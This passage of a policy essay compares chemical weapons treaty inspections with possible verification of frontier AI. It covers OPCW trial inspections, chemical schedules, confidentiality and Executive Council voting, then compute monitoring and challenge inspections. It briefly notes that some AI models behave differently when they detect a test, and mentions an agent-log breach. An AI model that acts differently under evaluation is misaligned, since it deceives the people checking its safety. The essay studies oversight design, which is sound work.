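By June 1991 the industry had gone much further, proposing random inspections of every plant able to make chemical weapons or their main ingredients, provided the procedures protected secrets. This would also have spread the burden beyond Western companies, which owned most of the plants covered by the original plan. Negotiators expanded the inspections, but by less than the industry had suggested. The companies' own government in Washington worried about American military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

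### The trial inspections

Governments tested inspections of chemical plants before they had a chemical weapons treaty. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reports that by March 1989 Brazil, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States had all held mock inspections at home. The American trial lasted three days at a West Virginia plant that its owner, Akzo, had volunteered. The plant made chemicals that could be used in weapons, so it would have faced regular inspections under the treaty. The governments planned to exchange their findings.

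India published its own trial report in 1990, and New Zealand did so in 1991. Several reports found that protecting secrets required cooperation between inspectors, government and the company, according to Greco (1991) in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Some disputes remained after the trials. Diplomats told Lewis that China, India and Brazil disliked an American proposal for unlimited inspections at another country's request, because these seemed intrusive and amounted to an accusation of cheating.

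### How inspectors reach a private plant

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members follow the treaty. Companies report to their own governments, which combine the information and send it to the OPCW. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says the country must declare past activities within 90 days of the end of each year and planned activities in advance.

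The OPCW groups chemicals by how easily someone could turn them into weapons and how much ordinary industry uses them. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a solvent used in ballpoint ink, but a chemist can turn it into mustard agent in one step. The Office of Technology Assessment set out these rules for routine inspections:

| Chemicals | Commercial use | Notice before an inspection | Usual time limit |
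|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Little or none | 24 hours | Set by agreement for each site |
| Schedule 2: possible weapons and other key ingredients | Low to moderate | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: older weapons and other ingredients | High | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other relevant organic chemicals | High | 120 hours | 24 hours |

In Australia, the OPCW chooses a declared plant and notifies the government's safeguards office, ASNO. Two officials usually escort the inspectors. The company gives a briefing, leads the tour, opens its records and answers questions. According to ASNO's *Chemical Weapons Inspection*, the officials and the company together are the "Inspected State Party" for the purposes of the treaty. In March 2019, inspectors spent two days at a plant in Victoria, confirmed Australia's declaration and found no undeclared Schedule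 1 production. It was one of 57 routine inspections in Australia since 1997.

A member that suspects cheating can also request a surprise inspection, called a challenge inspection, of a site in another member state. No government is known to have done so. Routine inspections also have limits. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons.

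### How the treaty protects secrets and still informs other countries

Inspectors may come from countries whose companies compete with the one they are visiting. The treaty therefore requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs and to inspect as unobtrusively as it can. A company can cover sensitive equipment, and its government can agree in advance with the OPCW on what the inspectors will see. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave the organization.

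A government can mark anything it supplies as confidential. The draft that Greco analysed had four classes of information: some for the public, some for member governments, some only for OPCW staff, and some that could never leave the factory. A company has no right under the treaty to mark a document itself, so it depends on its government to do so.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely receive one another's declarations and general reports on inspection results under its confidentiality annex. Nepal can therefore learn what Germany has declared and whether the inspections are working, without seeing how a German company makes its products. The OPCW also trains specialists and can send experts to help a country after a chemical attack. EU law provides much of this for AI to EU member states, but almost none of it to non-members such as Nepal.

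### The 41 seats

Every member of the OPCW has one vote at its annual conference. Between conferences, an Executive Council of 41 members supervises the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* divides the seats by region and normally reserves some of them for the countries with the largest chemical industries in that region:

| Region | Seats | Reserved for large chemical industries |
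|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, in turn | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The reserved seats belong to states, not companies. Each region has its own reserved seats, so an African country can qualify with an industry that is small by world standards. Countries without much of an industry take turns in the other 25 seats. Kenya and Rwanda served in 2024–25, alongside the United States, China and Germany.

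Important decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. The 16 countries in reserved seats could block a decision if they all opposed it, since only 25 votes would remain, but they could not pass one alone. Africa, Asia and Latin America together have 26 seats, so they need at least two votes from other regions to pass a decision. Stopping a challenge inspection takes three-quarters of the Council, or 31 votes.

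Members contribute to the OPCW's costs on a scale based on the UN's, so small, poor countries pay very little. But a member that falls two full years behind on its payments can lose its vote.

### Would these designs work for AI?

| | Ozone | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few dozen companies | Tens of thousands of chemical plants | A handful of companies, chiefly in two countries |
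| Substitutes | Other refrigerants and propellants | Ordinary chemicals, which companies already sold | None for a more capable model |
| What an inspector can measure | Amounts made and traded | Amounts, records and chemical samples | Chips, electricity, records and test results |
| Speed of change | Reviews at least every four years | Full reviews every five years | New models every few months |
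| Companies' main stake | A small part of the largest producer's sales | Compliance costs and trade secrets | Their central business |
| Home states | The United States supported a treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union supported a treaty | The United States rejects global governance of AI |

The small number of frontier AI producers makes inspection easier. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. An inspectorate for frontier AI could be much smaller than the OPCW, but it would have to deal with very powerful companies and governments, whereas the OPCW can spread its attention over thousands of plants.

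AI is harder to measure. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that software spreads easily and escapes monitoring, so governments have concentrated on controlling hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws directly on the OPCW's methods. It proposes chips that report how people use them, computing records from cloud companies that know who their customers are, audits of large data centres, and challenge inspections when a government suspects someone has exceeded a limit on computing power.

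Such a system could probably detect a very large secret training run, but it would reveal much less about what the finished model can do. Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, whereas a sample of nerve agent gives the same result whoever tests it. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend heavily on computing power, and accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case for his proposals. Developers keep getting more from the same chips, so any limit based on computing power would need regular revision.

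Chip counts would not have revealed the Medicare breach either. An inspector would have had to examine agent logs or check whether OpenAI reviewed them properly. Such an inspection would be closer to checking a factory's safety procedures than to weighing its chemicals, and would expose more secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that governments will refuse checks that reveal too much about their industries or their own activities. The chemical weapons talks support this, since the American government resisted wider inspections that its companies had offered to accept.

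Members of the ozone treaty can tighten existing limits quickly, by a vote that binds everyone, without waiting for each parliament to ratify the change. An AI treaty could let members update tests and thresholds the same way every few months, though a government worried about sovereignty might refuse to join on those terms.

AI differs most from the ozone and chemical weapons cases in the companies' interests. A producer could stop selling CFCs and sell a substitute to the same customers, and chemical companies had already given up making weapons. OpenAI has no comparable replacement for its best model, so a ban on building more capable systems would cost it far more. Narrower rules would be easier to accept, because a developer can sell a model with better safeguards, or release it a month later after outside tests, and still keep its customers. Frontier developers also share two of the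 chemical industry's motives for supporting a treaty, which are to protect their reputations and to influence the rules.

### Deadlines, trade and votes in an AI treaty

A ten-year delay for poorer countries made sense for CFCs because each of them used little, but it would be risky for AI because a single dangerous model can cause harm everywhere. Poorer countries could instead get more time to set up a testing team or an incident office, while developers everywhere followed the same safety rules from the start. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way, giving every member the same reporting and inspection duties. Equal duties would partly address Pakistan's fear of gatekeeping, provided poorer countries received help to meet them.

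The treaties' trade limits would not work well for AI. Belfield proposes that only countries with approved rules for frontier AI should be able to import advanced chips. This could persuade Brazil or Kenya to join, but other countries cannot put the same pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The incentive would work mainly on countries that do not build frontier AI. The import rule could also become the kind of gatekeeping Pakistan described.

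Poorer countries have less bargaining power over AI than China and India had over CFCs, because they cannot threaten to produce frontier models on a large scale. They may have more influence over rules on downloadable models and cross-border misuse, where their cooperation matters more.

Equal groups of voters would have to be defined carefully. If one group contained only the main home states, the United States and China, a majority would require both, giving each a veto. If it contained all six countries whose companies signed the original Seoul commitments, a majority would require four votes, so neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone. The first version gives the United States a better reason to join but gives Kenya less influence. A council like the OPCW's would reserve seats for countries with large AI industries and rotate the rest among other countries, but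 none of these versions solves the home-state problem.

### What could be copied without a treaty

Trial inspections are the most promising feature to copy first. Akzo opened its plant to a trial inspection almost four years before governments signed the chemical weapons treaty. Anthropic or OpenAI could invite British, Kenyan and Brazilian testers to spend a few days checking how it isolates models, reviews agent logs and reports accidents. The testers could begin with old records and a model already on sale, with secret material covered or kept on the company's premises. They would learn what an inspector needs to see, and the company would learn which secrets an inspection puts at risk. The American government could still object, but its security argument would be weaker if the visit involved no unreleased model.

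The UN's AI panel could adopt the ozone panel's rules on disclosure and exclusion from discussions before its full report in 2027, through its own procedures or a General Assembly decision. The UN could also set up technical committees with industry experts and an equal number of people from developing countries. These committees might assess how well models work in neglected languages, or how much a small testing institute costs.

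Governments could give the Global Fund for AI a committee with seven donor members and seven recipient members, and the same voting rule. Donors would keep enough control to justify contributing, and recipients could block a plan that spent all the money on chips. The fund could start with one office in each country, like the national ozone offices. A few people in each office would receive incident notices, read test results and advise ministries before they buy AI systems.

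AI companies could also make a joint offer, as the chemical industry did in Canberra. Through the Frontier Model Forum, they could publish a common form for yearly declarations on tests, safeguards and serious incidents, and send the same version to any government that wants it. Without a law, nobody could make them complete it honestly, but governments would at least have a form ready if they later made it compulsory.
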